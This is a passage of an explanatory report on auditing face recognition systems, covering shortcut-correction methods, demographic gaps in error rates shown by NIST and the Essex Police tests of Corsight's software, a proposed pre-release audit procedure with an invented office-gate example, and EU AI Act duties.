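Delzer and Bender then compared five ways of correcting the classifiers. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of answer and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to combinations with high losses. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that represents the cue and removes it, much as a developer can remove a beard direction from a template. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

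In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a generator alters each photograph until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the generator has only made the watermark bolder, the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered photograph to the training data with its original label. Retraining on these photographs weakens the classifier's association between the watermark and smiling.

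The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of answer and cue.

| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, stricter version | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smile, other version | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair, stricter version | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, other version | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |

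CFKD did best in all four face tasks and in six of the study's nine tasks overall. It's hard to tell how large its lead would be in practice. The teacher was meant to be a human expert, but the researchers used a model trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. Bender also helped invent CFKD. On the other hand, the researchers gave the four competing methods the true cue label of every image, which developers seldom have either. In the stricter smile task, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% when it had to use labels from the clusters instead.

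CFKD is promising for inspection because nobody has to name the cue beforehand. The generator looks for whatever reverses the decision, and the teacher only has to say whether the reversal was justified. Delzer and Bender describe a measure that summarises the teacher's verdicts:

feedback accuracy = altered images whose right answer really changed / all altered images

For face recognition, the generator would alter a photograph until the model no longer matched it to a reference image of the same person, and people would judge whether the face still belonged to that person. If the judges said yes for 150 of 200 altered photographs, they would agree with the model on only the other 50, so the feedback accuracy would be 0.25. The inspector could then sort the 150 by what had changed, and might find that the generator had added glasses to 60 of them.

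Delzer and Bender tested the method only on classifiers. With faces, it would depend on a generator that can change one cue without changing the rest of the face, and the generator might not be able to produce a cue that was rare in its training data. The judges would also need to see unaltered pairs mixed in with the altered ones, to show how often they mistake two ordinary photographs of one person for different people.

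## Error rates by group and tests in the field

Testers usually check whether a face recognition system works equally well for everyone by running ordinary photographs or video through it and comparing error rates between groups such as women and men. This can reveal a problem even if the testers don't suspect a particular cue beforehand. For example, if a model confuses young women because it relies on make-up, their false match rate (FMR) will be high. But their FMR would also be high if the model had been trained on too few young women, so this kind of test can show which groups are affected but seldom identifies the cause.

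*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that judge a person's sex from one photograph. This is a different task from comparing two faces, but people often cite the study as early evidence of gaps in error rates between groups in face recognition. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, written for Essex Police, cites the study's finding that the programs did best for men and white people but doesn't mention the difference in task.

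### False matches and false non-matches

In 2019, NIST published results for nearly 200 recognition algorithms, based on more than 18 million photographs, and most of them performed differently for different groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that searches of 1.6 million US mugshots produced more false positives for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate, so differences between people's faces do not make a large gap unavoidable.

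According to NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on photo quality. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an angle. False matches differ between groups even in good photos, because some algorithms give pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs in another. NIST names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause. It adds that glasses and reflections can in principle cause false matches too, but only with particular algorithms, so developers can't rule this out from other companies' results.

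The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) illustrates how far the two kinds of error can diverge. In live facial recognition, police cameras scan passers-by, and software raises an alert if a face resembles one on a watchlist. The table shows results for a watchlist of about 180,000 pictures at a threshold of 40, more lenient than the police setting of 55.

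| Group | Correctly identified | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 95.3% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 96.0% | 2.00% |
| Black women | 96.4% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 98.6% | 3.14% |
| White women | 94.2% | 0.24% |
| White men | 94.1% | 0.35% |
| Everyone | 95.4% | 2.93% |

The share of people the system missed varies between groups by a factor of about four, and the false alert rate by a factor of about 43. The second figure is imprecise because white women had hardly any false alerts, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Someone who looked only at correct identifications would think the system served Black women slightly better than average.

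A system's overall false alert rate can meet a standard even when its rate for one group does not. Police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory estimates an overall rate of 1 in 1,900, but its figures imply a rate of about 1 in 375 for Black women.

NIST's search test results also need careful interpretation. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.3% of searches return a false positive, as Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* explains. This makes miss rates comparable across algorithms, but most of the false positives could still fall on one group.

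For one-to-one comparison, NIST calculates a separate FMR for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It compares different people who share all three traits, so the test excludes easy pairs such as an old man and a young woman. Its summary table, last updated in March 2025, summarizes the differences between groups in several ways. If four groups have FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 40 in 100,000, the worst rate is 40 times the best, 9.5 times the geometric mean and 3.4 times the arithmetic mean. The last ratio is low because the worst group itself raises the arithmetic mean.

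Subtracting the best rate from the worst makes a model look even fairer at a strict threshold. Suppose that scores for pairs of strangers follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.08, centred on 0.04 in one group and 0.09 in another. At a threshold of 0.34, the second group's FMR is about 10 times the first's. Raising the threshold to 0.42 increases that ratio to 18 but shrinks the difference between the two rates to about a fiftieth of what it was.

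Essex Police received a figure of this kind from its supplier, Corsight. Jennings reports false match rates (FMRs) of 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women, and presents the difference of 0.0006 as the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested. The rate for Black women is 2.2 times the rate for white women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST had no information to support the company's figures.

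The leading algorithms now differ little in overall accuracy. *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* (Biometric Update) reports that in NIST's October and November 2026 results, four developers share the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) on mugshots, 0.20% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and twelve more are at 0.21%. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes the differences between groups as persistent. A buyer choosing among those sixteen developers would learn more from the group results than from a difference of 0.01 percentage points in FNMR.

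### From a gap to a cause

*Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) lists causes that earlier researchers have proposed for differences in error rates between groups, including hairstyle, facial hair, make-up, the brightness of the face and unbalanced training data. The Notre Dame researchers tested the effects of hair and the visible area of the face by selecting matched photographs of women and men.

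For brightness, a developer can keep all the photographs and reweight the errors. The developer sorts the photographs into bands from dark to bright and calculates

adjusted FNMR of group A = Σ_b (share of group B's photographs in band *b*) × (FNMR of group A in band *b*)

In an invented example, half of group A's photographs are dark, compared with a tenth of group B's. Group A's false non-match rate is 3.2% on dark photographs and 0.8% on bright ones, or 2.0% overall, while group B's overall rate is 1.0%. If only a tenth of group A's photographs were dark, its rate would be 0.1 × 3.2% + 0.9 × 0.8% = 1.04%. Brightness would account for nearly the whole gap, and better lighting might fix it. If group A's rate were 2.0% on both dark and bright photographs, adjusting for brightness would not change it, and the developer would have to look for another cause.

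This adjustment can't tell dark skin from a dark exposure. Photographing the same people at several exposures would separate the two.

Researchers can test the effect of training data by retraining the network and changing only the data. Huber and colleagues trained one network on a balanced set of 1.2 million images in four groups, then trained four more, leaving out one group each time. They tested all five on 6,000 pairs per group, using the datasets' own group names. The last column shows the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

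| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.92% | 93.30% | 95.67% | 94.02% | 1.64 |
| Without African | 80.25% | 92.33% | 94.88% | 93.15% | 3.86 |
| Without Asian | 92.30% | 83.97% | 95.22% | 93.32% | 3.35 |
| Without Caucasian | 91.93% | 92.78% | 90.88% | 93.10% | 1.32 |
| Without Indian | 92.05% | 92.73% | 95.28% | 90.17% | 2.08 |

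Leaving African faces out of the training data lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on African pairs and by less than one point on each of the other groups. The smaller training set can't explain that pattern, because it would have hurt every group. So training data can cause a gap. It isn't the only cause, because the network trained on balanced data still made 1.64 times as many errors on African pairs as on Caucasian ones.

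The network trained without Caucasian faces has the lowest error ratio, but it is less accurate than the balanced network for all four groups. A developer who chose between them by error ratio alone would therefore pick the less accurate network.

### Bias in the frequency domain

The main experiment in *Frequency Matters* looked for differences that have no particular location on the face. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad differences of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as eyelashes. Huber and colleagues converted both photographs of a pair into frequencies, deleted one narrow band from each, converted them back and compared them again. For each band *b* they calculated

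h_b = | score of the intact pair − score of the pair without band *b* |

and scaled the results to add up to 1. If deleting four bands in turn changes a score by 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the bands' shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

All seven networks, the five in the table and the existing AdaFace and ElasticFace, relied most on low frequencies. For African pairs, the networks relied more on low frequencies and less on high ones than they did for other groups, except AdaFace, which relied more on both. For Asian pairs, they mostly relied more on high frequencies. Leaving a group out of training usually increased the differences between groups, mainly in the lowest frequency bands.

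Huber and colleagues conclude that networks use different frequencies for different groups and that this may be linked to bias. But the link is loose, because AdaFace and ElasticFace had less distinct frequency differences than the deliberately biased networks, even though their error ratios of 2.23 and 2.15 were higher than that of the network trained without Indian faces. The measure also does not show whether deleting a frequency band raised or lowered the score, and the networks had not been trained on photographs with a band missing.

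The lowest band presumably contains the overall brightness of the face, so the result for African pairs could reflect skin tone, exposure or the broad shape of the face. To test this, a developer could equalise the brightness of all the photographs and repeat the measurement. If the difference disappeared, brightness would be the better explanation. The researchers leave for future work whether reducing the frequency differences would also reduce the accuracy gap.

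### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police has used Corsight's software since August 2024, at a threshold of 55. The force had earlier said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, but that figure came from tests of a different company's algorithm. Scores are distributed differently from one network to another, so a threshold that suits one may be too lenient or too strict for another.

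The force then commissioned two tests of the software it was using. The National Physical Laboratory replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, during which 401 recruits had each walked past the cameras about ten times. The University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025.

| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
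|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Black participants compared with white participants | 3.2 points higher | About 10 points higher |

The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in correct identifications by sex, ethnicity or age. According to the Cambridge report, quoted in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, the system was "statistically significantly more likely" to identify Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. It also identified men more often than women.

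Conditions probably explain much of the difference in overall accuracy. The National Physical Laboratory used reference photographs taken the same day, the weather was bright every day of filming, and the recruits were told not to look down at their phones. Even so, the rate varied from 84% to 93% between days. Real watchlist photographs may be years old, and February light is weaker, but neither test isolates the effect of any of these conditions.

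The difference between Black and white participants in the National Physical Laboratory report isn't statistically significant, but there may still be a gap. The report's standard errors give a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 7 points, which excludes a 10-point gap under the conditions of 2022 but allows for a sizeable one.

The same bias in the scores would produce a smaller gap in an easier test. Suppose the scores of people on the watchlist follow a normal curve, and Black participants score a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white participants. When the system identifies half the people, the threshold is in the middle of the curve, where many scores are close to it, and the gap is 10 points. When the system identifies 89%, the threshold is in the thin lower tail and the gap is only about 4.7 points, well within the interval. So the two results are compatible,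 and both show a gap in the same direction.

More Black recruits attended on 28 July 2022 than on the other dates, and that day had the highest rate of correct identification. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that this contributed to the group differences it measured. Comparing participants within each day would remove the effect.

There is less evidence on false alerts. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory recorded seven false alerts from three people, and the group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. Because those five alerts came from the same person, they are not five independent signs of a problem with Black women's faces. She may resemble someone on the watchlist.

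In the Cambridge study, four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only one participant in four was. Wilding and Booth quote the report's conclusion that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", whereas Jennings says the study found no disparity in incorrect identification at a threshold of 55. The two statements may refer to different thresholds. If the six errors were independent, four or more would involve Black participants by chance about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but it depends heavily on a single case.

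### The pause and what it left unexplained

Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, and its own documents give different reasons. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts within nine days, while the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes it to the Cambridge findings.

The force examined each false alert. A watchlist picture of only 1.9 kilobytes caused the first. In the second, two similar-looking people scored 55.19, just above the threshold. In the third, a side view of a missing child scored 75.46 against a passer-by. The National Physical Laboratory saw no false alert above 61, but its test was unlikely to reveal a problem with side views because it had enrolled custody-style photographs, which show people from the front. The force has since set a minimum face size for watchlist pictures, which should prevent errors like the first but not the third.

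By February 2026, Jennings had counted four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces. The National Physical Laboratory's estimate implies about 50 for watchlists of the size Essex uses. That estimate depends mostly on the one woman with five alerts, so the difference isn't surprising. Nobody can tell from deployment records how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows who walked past.

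Neither test shows why the system identified Black participants more often. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible reason. Differences in lighting, headwear or the reference photographs could also contribute, and the error rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

The 2022 video could help distinguish between these explanations, because the National Physical Laboratory had already used it to test software from another company, NEC. If both systems showed the same gap, the video or the choice of recruits would be a likely cause, whereas a gap only in Corsight's results would more likely come from its network. Some recruits wore sunhats or sunglasses, so a developer could also edit these out of the frames and measure how the scores changed.

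The force instead consulted the Police Chief Scientific Adviser about the threshold. He advised against setting it below 50 without exceptional need, or above 55, because the system would then miss too many offenders. According to Essex Police, he also said that a threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people, but that this gain might not justify raising the false alarm rate by 0.23%.

That increase appears to refer to the test watchlist of 180,000. For a list of about 2,000, the average in Essex, it would be about 0.0026%, or roughly one extra false alert per deployment of 34,000 faces. The trade-off is therefore closer than it looks from the quoted figures, though the extra alerts might still fall mainly on one group.

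Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and said it was ready to resume. Corsight says it has since reduced the disparity, but the changed algorithm needs to be tested again.

### The Police National Database

British police also use the Police National Database to search stored custody photographs for matches to pictures of unknown suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the search algorithm, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the laboratory found in 2024 that the algorithm would return more false matches for some groups at the threshold then in use.

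Officials raised the threshold, which reduced both false matches and successful ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month after police complained about how it worked in practice. The group test had shown which groups would have more false matches at the lower threshold, but not how many lost leads were worth accepting to prevent them.

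Moving the threshold also left the algorithm unchanged. If pairs of strangers score higher in one group than in another, a stricter threshold reduces false matches in both groups but can increase the ratio between the two rates, as in the example with the two normal curves. To remove the cause, a developer would have to find what raises those scores and retrain the model, which a police force can't do with a purchased product.

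The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update reports that police inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the old algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

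## Running an audit before release

Error rates, saliency maps and image edits each provide some evidence of what a face recognition model relies on. To use that evidence in a release decision, a developer has to choose the order of the tests, decide beforehand which results would stop the release, and keep records that someone else can check.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a widely cited procedure that companies can use to audit their own AI systems. One of its two examples is a hypothetical photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

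| Stage | What the auditors do | In the photo booth example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and whom it could harm | The worst likely outcome is an excluded or dissatisfied customer |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and start a list of possible failures | The camera may not respond to people with autism, or to people who don't smile in formal pictures |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents on data and model | The training photographs are unbalanced in age and skin tone |
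| Testing | Try inputs likely to cause the listed failures, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | The detector works less well for some groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs | Retrain on more varied faces, and leave the feature off until the customer agrees to it |

An artifact in this framework is a document, such as a description of the training data. The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a method aerospace and medical device engineers use to anticipate how a design could fail.

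The example also shows why auditors should check the documents they collect. Raji and colleagues describe the faces in CelebA, the smile detector's training set, as 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. The labels are probably swapped, since CelebA consists mostly of light-skinned celebrities. An auditor who relied on these figures would ask for more photographs of lighter-skinned people, when the set probably needs more of darker-skinned people.

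Both the paper's clients are invented, so the examples show how the stages fit together but not how many faults such an audit would catch. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and Raji and colleagues suggest that the company might cancel that project. They don't say how good a result has to be, such as how nearly equal a classifier's performance across groups must be. Safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, and Raji and colleagues think something similar could work here, but they don't propose a number.

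In 2022, Liu and colleagues adapted the framework to medical AI in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, which includes exploratory error analysis, where auditors look through a model's mistakes for patterns that nobody had listed. For face recognition, *Explainability Protocol and Methods* (Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues, 2023) gives two uses for explanations that matter before release: debugging a model during development and judging whether it is suitable for real use. To judge suitability, developers need a rule as well as an explanation, because they can't decide whether to release a model just from seeing some colour on the hair in a map.

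### A sequence for a face matcher

The sequence below adapts the five stages to a face matcher and adds the experiments such a model needs. Some parts are established practice and others come from research, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal with no track record.

| Step | What the developer produces | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| State the use and the population | Cameras, threshold, age of the reference images, groups served | Established |
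| List acceptable and unacceptable cues | A list with the error that each cue would cause | Proposal, modelled on failure analysis |
| Draw pairs | Errors, near-threshold pairs, and random pairs from each group | Testing by group is established, the rest is a proposal |
| Make and combine maps | Average influence of each region | Research method |
| Turn oddities into hypotheses | Predictions that a test could contradict | Proposal |
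| Intervene | Change in errors after an edit and after a control edit | Research method |
| Apply the release rule | A pass or a fail | Established for safety risks, a proposal for cues |
| Repair, retest and record | A new model and a file of all results | Records are established, the search for a replacement cue is a proposal |

Developers must list the cues they consider reasonable before they look at the heat maps, because someone who has already seen the ears highlighted can easily think of a reason why comparing ears makes sense. The list should also be specific to how the model will be used.

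When choosing pairs for the maps, the developer includes false matches and false non-matches, because those decisions need explaining. Pairs that score close to the threshold are also useful, since even a weak cue can reverse those decisions. The developer also includes random pairs from each group for comparison. Without them, the developer can't tell whether colour at the hairline is specific to the errors or appears in every map the method makes.

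A sample chosen this way contains far too many difficult pairs to give a rate for the whole system. To estimate how common a pattern is in use, the developer weights each kind of pair by its real frequency:

overall share = Σ_h W_h p_h

where W_h is the share of all comparisons that belong to type *h*, and p_h is the share of that type in the sample that shows the pattern. Suppose the hair dominates the map in 50% of near-threshold pairs and 10% of the others. If only 2% of comparisons are near the threshold, the overall share is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 10% = 10.8%.

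Developers then turn each odd pattern in the maps into a prediction that could prove false, such as "If a woman ties her hair back, the model will reject her more often than if she retakes the photograph with her hair unchanged." "The model looks at the hair" is too vague to test. It helps to write down rival explanations at the same time, because they determine which control edit the test needs, as with the patch on the cheek in the glasses example.

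### Writing the release rule

The developer sets a release rule before seeing any results. The rule needs to limit error rates, both overall and for each group, and how much an unacceptable cue may change those rates. It should also name the person who can make exceptions and require written reasons for each one.

The rule has to allow for chance. A model that rejects 9 of 1,000 mated pairs has a measured false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.9%, but its true rate could easily be above 1%. One solution is to compare the limit with the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval:

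upper end = p + 1.645 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of pairs. For 9 errors in 1,000 the upper end is about 1.4%, so the model would fail a limit of 1%. For 90 errors in 10,000 it is 1.06%, still a narrow fail. The formula is unreliable when there are only a few errors, and useless when there are none. With no errors in *n* independent pairs, the upper end is roughly 3/n, so a developer would need about 30,000 pairs without a single false match to support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000.

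If the same people appear in many pairs, the developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole people instead of single pairs.

Retesting weakens any pass rule because it gives a faulty model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the developer makes five minor changes that don't fix the fault and retests independently after each one, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping one set of photographs sealed until the final test and using it only once. The records should also include every failed attempt, so that readers can see how many tries the model took to pass.

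### An entry gate

In this invented case, a company wants gates at its four office entrances. An employee taps a badge, and the gate compares a new photograph with that employee's reference image. The developer sets the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 and will reset it for each new model. The release rule has four limits, and the upper end of the interval has to stay within each one:

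- The FNMR may be at most 1% overall and 1.5% in any group.
- The background may add at most 0.3 percentage points to the FNMR.
- The background may not double the FMR.
- A changed hairstyle may add at most 1.5 points to the FNMR, because the company accepts hair as a weak supporting cue.

The model rejects 60 of 10,000 mated pairs, which is well within the first limit. The developer then makes maps for the errors, the near-threshold pairs and a random sample. A 10-pixel border covers about a third of the crop's area. It receives 20% of the total influence in correctly accepted pairs but 45% in false matches. A second map method, which works differently, gives a similar result.

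The border contains hair, ears and the wall behind the employee. The company took its training photographs during a trial in which most people used the same entrance every day. Each entrance has a different wall, so the wall was correlated with the person's name. The test photographs came from the same trial, which would explain why the error rates looked good.

The easiest fix is a tighter crop. The developer covers the border with grey, leaving the face the same size, and the FNMR rises to 2.4%. That is well over the limit, so the company can't release the model with this crop. The cause of the rise is also unclear. The model may have relied on the wall in the background, the crop may have hidden useful detail at the jaw and ears, or the grey border itself may have caused errors.

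To separate these explanations, the developer cuts out each head and pastes it onto the wall from a different entrance. As a control, the developer pastes the same head onto the wall from another photograph of the original entrance. Both edits leave the same kind of seam around the hair. The model rejects 210 of 10,000 pairs with the different entrance and 70 of 10,000 with the control, so the look of the entrance adds 1.4 percentage points to the rejection rate.

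A shared background also makes the model more likely to match two strangers. In 100,000 non-mated pairs, the model makes 10 false matches with the original photographs, 55 when both people have the same wall behind them, and 8 when the walls differ. Someone who stole a badge would therefore have a better chance of passing as the owner at the owner's usual entrance. The model fails both limits on the background.

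The developer collects photographs of the same employees at other entrances and retrains the model, replacing the wall at random in each training image. The developer next tests the model on people and walls that were not in the training data.

| Test | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections in 10,000 mated pairs, unedited | 60 | 80 |
| Same pairs, wall from the same entrance | 70 | 81 |
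| Same pairs, wall from a different entrance | 210 | 85 |
| False matches in 100,000 non-mated pairs, same wall | 55 | 12 |

The retrained model looks slightly worse on unedited photographs, because the first model could use the wall as a cue, which made the test easier. The retrained model makes far fewer errors at an unfamiliar entrance. The upper end of the range for its FNMR is 0.95%, just inside the limit. The upper end for its 12 false matches is about 19, just under the permitted 20.

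The developer now has to check whether another cue has replaced the wall. Sarridis and colleagues found that in classifiers trained on two planted cues, the less influential one can appear far down the ranking. In the new maps of false matches, the border's share has fallen from 45% to 25%, while the share of the hair inside the border has risen from 15% to 22%. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, the hair would have reached about 20% if all the remaining regions had grown in proportion, so most of its rise is not evidence of a replacement.

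An experiment is more informative than that comparison. The developer photographs 500 employees again, both with their usual hair and with it tied back, let down or combed differently. The retrained model rejects 16 of 2,000 pairs with unchanged hair and 30 of 2,000 with changed hair, an increase of 0.7 percentage points. After allowing for repeated people, the increase could be as high as about 1.2 points, which is within the limit. The first model's increase on the same photographs was 0.6 points, so there is little sign that the retrained model relies on hair in place of the wall, though a sample this size couldn't detect a small increase.

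One group, with only 800 mated pairs, still fails. The model rejects 8 of them, a measured rate of 1.0%, but the upper end is about 1.6%, above the group limit of 1.5%. The failure comes from a lack of data, so the company decides to collect 1,200 more pairs and count them together with the first 800. Fixing the number in advance prevents the company from stopping as soon as the result looks good. The model rejects 19 of the 2,000 pairs in total, which lowers the upper end to about 1.3%, so it passes.

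The record includes the failed model, the grey border and the first result for the small group. If the company later opens a fifth entrance with a glass wall, whoever runs the gates can see from the record that backgrounds caused problems before and test the new entrance first.

### A buyer who sees only scores

Many organisations buy a face matcher without ever seeing its weights or training data, but they can still do much of the audit. A buyer who receives similarity scores can measure error rates by group, edit images, and make saliency maps with a masking method such as CorrRISE. Buyers can't retrain the model, and they can remove a direction from the templates only if the product returns those templates.

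If the product returns only "match" or "no match", the buyer can sometimes estimate scores by changing the threshold. A pair that matches at 0.40 and fails at 0.45 scores between the two. If the supplier has fixed the threshold, the buyer can only count the edits that reverse a decision. This requires many more pairs because most edits don't move a score across the threshold.

Buyers have an advantage over developers because they can photograph the system's future users with the cameras it will use. These photographs are unlikely to be in the training data. A supplier's test set may contain people or settings from the training photographs, and a buyer has no direct way to check.

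An update after purchase may also bring a new network, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. The contract should let the buyer test the product, require notice of updates, and allow the buyer to test each update before it goes live. It should also oblige the supplier to disclose known failures. The buyer can ask for the full list of cues that the supplier tested, including the ones that caused problems. If the list shows no problems, the supplier may only have tested superficially.

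### Why a self-audit needs an outside check

Internal auditors can examine training data and earlier versions of a model, while outsiders often see only its outputs. Raji and colleagues treat this access as the main strength of an internal audit. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warn that an audit can become reputation management.

A poor model can pass an audit without anyone cheating, because the developer chooses the cues to test, the size of the image edits and the limits for passing, and may be generous in each choice. A developer can also make a model's explanations look sensible without changing its decisions. An outside auditor should therefore make new explanation maps and run new edits on the version that the company will release, because maps supplied by the company are not independent evidence.

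Researchers sort audits by who conducts them. The AI Now Institute describes first-party audits as internal. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, while a third-party auditor has no contract with the company. A contractor gets better access than a third-party auditor but may want to be hired again. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study of the auditing field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, points out that audits remain poorly defined, which makes it hard to verify a claim that a company has had its system audited.

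A customer can check such a claim more easily by asking which version the auditors tested, at what threshold, on how many people and against which limits, and who chose the test. The two outside tests of the Essex system gave quite different results, so an outside audit isn't necessarily conclusive.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and its rules for "high-risk" systems matter most for face recognition. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes "remote biometric identification systems", such as software that searches a database for a face captured by a surveillance camera. It excludes biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so most one-to-one matching, including unlocking a phone, is not on the list.

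Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how people encounter it as well as on how many comparisons it makes. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, treats cameras in the walls of a stadium as high-risk if operators use them to identify offenders after an incident. A camera at the stadium entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people is not high-risk, even though it compares one face with many, because visitors actively step in front of it. Systems that only control access to secure premises are not high-risk either. The high-risk duties would therefore probably not apply to the invented office gate, although its model could have the same fault as one in a police search system.

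The examples are not conclusive, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company that supplies a high-risk system has several duties to which an audit is relevant:

| Part of the Act | Duty | Audit results that help |
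|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for harmful bias | Error rates by group, description of the training photographs |
| Article 13, transparency | Give users instructions and enough information to interpret the output | Threshold, known failures, conditions of the tests |
| Article 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state it | Error rates, results of image edits |
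| Article 43, conformity | Have the system assessed before it goes on the market | The complete audit file |

The supplier of a remote biometric identification system can carry out the conformity assessment itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (technical standards the EU recognises for this purpose) or common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation approved for the task, must do it. If the system is for police or migration authorities, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body. Biometric systems are the only ones on the Act's high-risk list for which it provides this outside assessment.

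None of these articles requires saliency maps or any other particular explanation method. Article 13 requires output that users can interpret, which a supplier might try to achieve with a clear score and good instructions. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't require tracing a score back to pixels. Even so, a developer who uses a saliency map to find that a model relies on a shortcut has useful evidence for the duties on bias and accuracy. Future standards and guidelines could be more specific about explanation methods.

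### Dates, test data and access after the 2026 changes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. For the listed uses, including remote biometric identification, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems on the market before that date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule on design changes could discourage repairs. If retraining a model to remove a shortcut counted as a significant change, the supplier would have to meet all the duties at once, while a competitor that left its model alone would not.

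Testing by group often needs labels such as ethnic origin, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The new Article 4a allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It also covers developers of systems outside the high-risk list, such as the maker of an office gate, but doesn't require them to run these tests.

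Two of its conditions complicate an audit. Other parties are not allowed to access the protected data, so it is harder to give an outside auditor the labelled photographs. The developer could run the auditor's code internally and share only the error counts, but the auditor would have to trust the labels. The developer must also delete the protected data once the bias has been corrected or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first, so a test of next year's version may need new volunteers.

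The regulation helps some buyers get information and access from suppliers. A company that builds a high-risk system around someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. If a company turns an existing product into a high-risk system, the original supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes and provide access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out such a use. A buyer could use these provisions to ask for similarity scores or templates, although the text doesn't mention either. An organisation that only installs a finished product doesn't get the same rights.

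### Standards and principles

ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, covers how to measure and report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. It gives developers a common way to carry out the group tests in an audit. These tests can reveal a performance gap between groups but not its cause.

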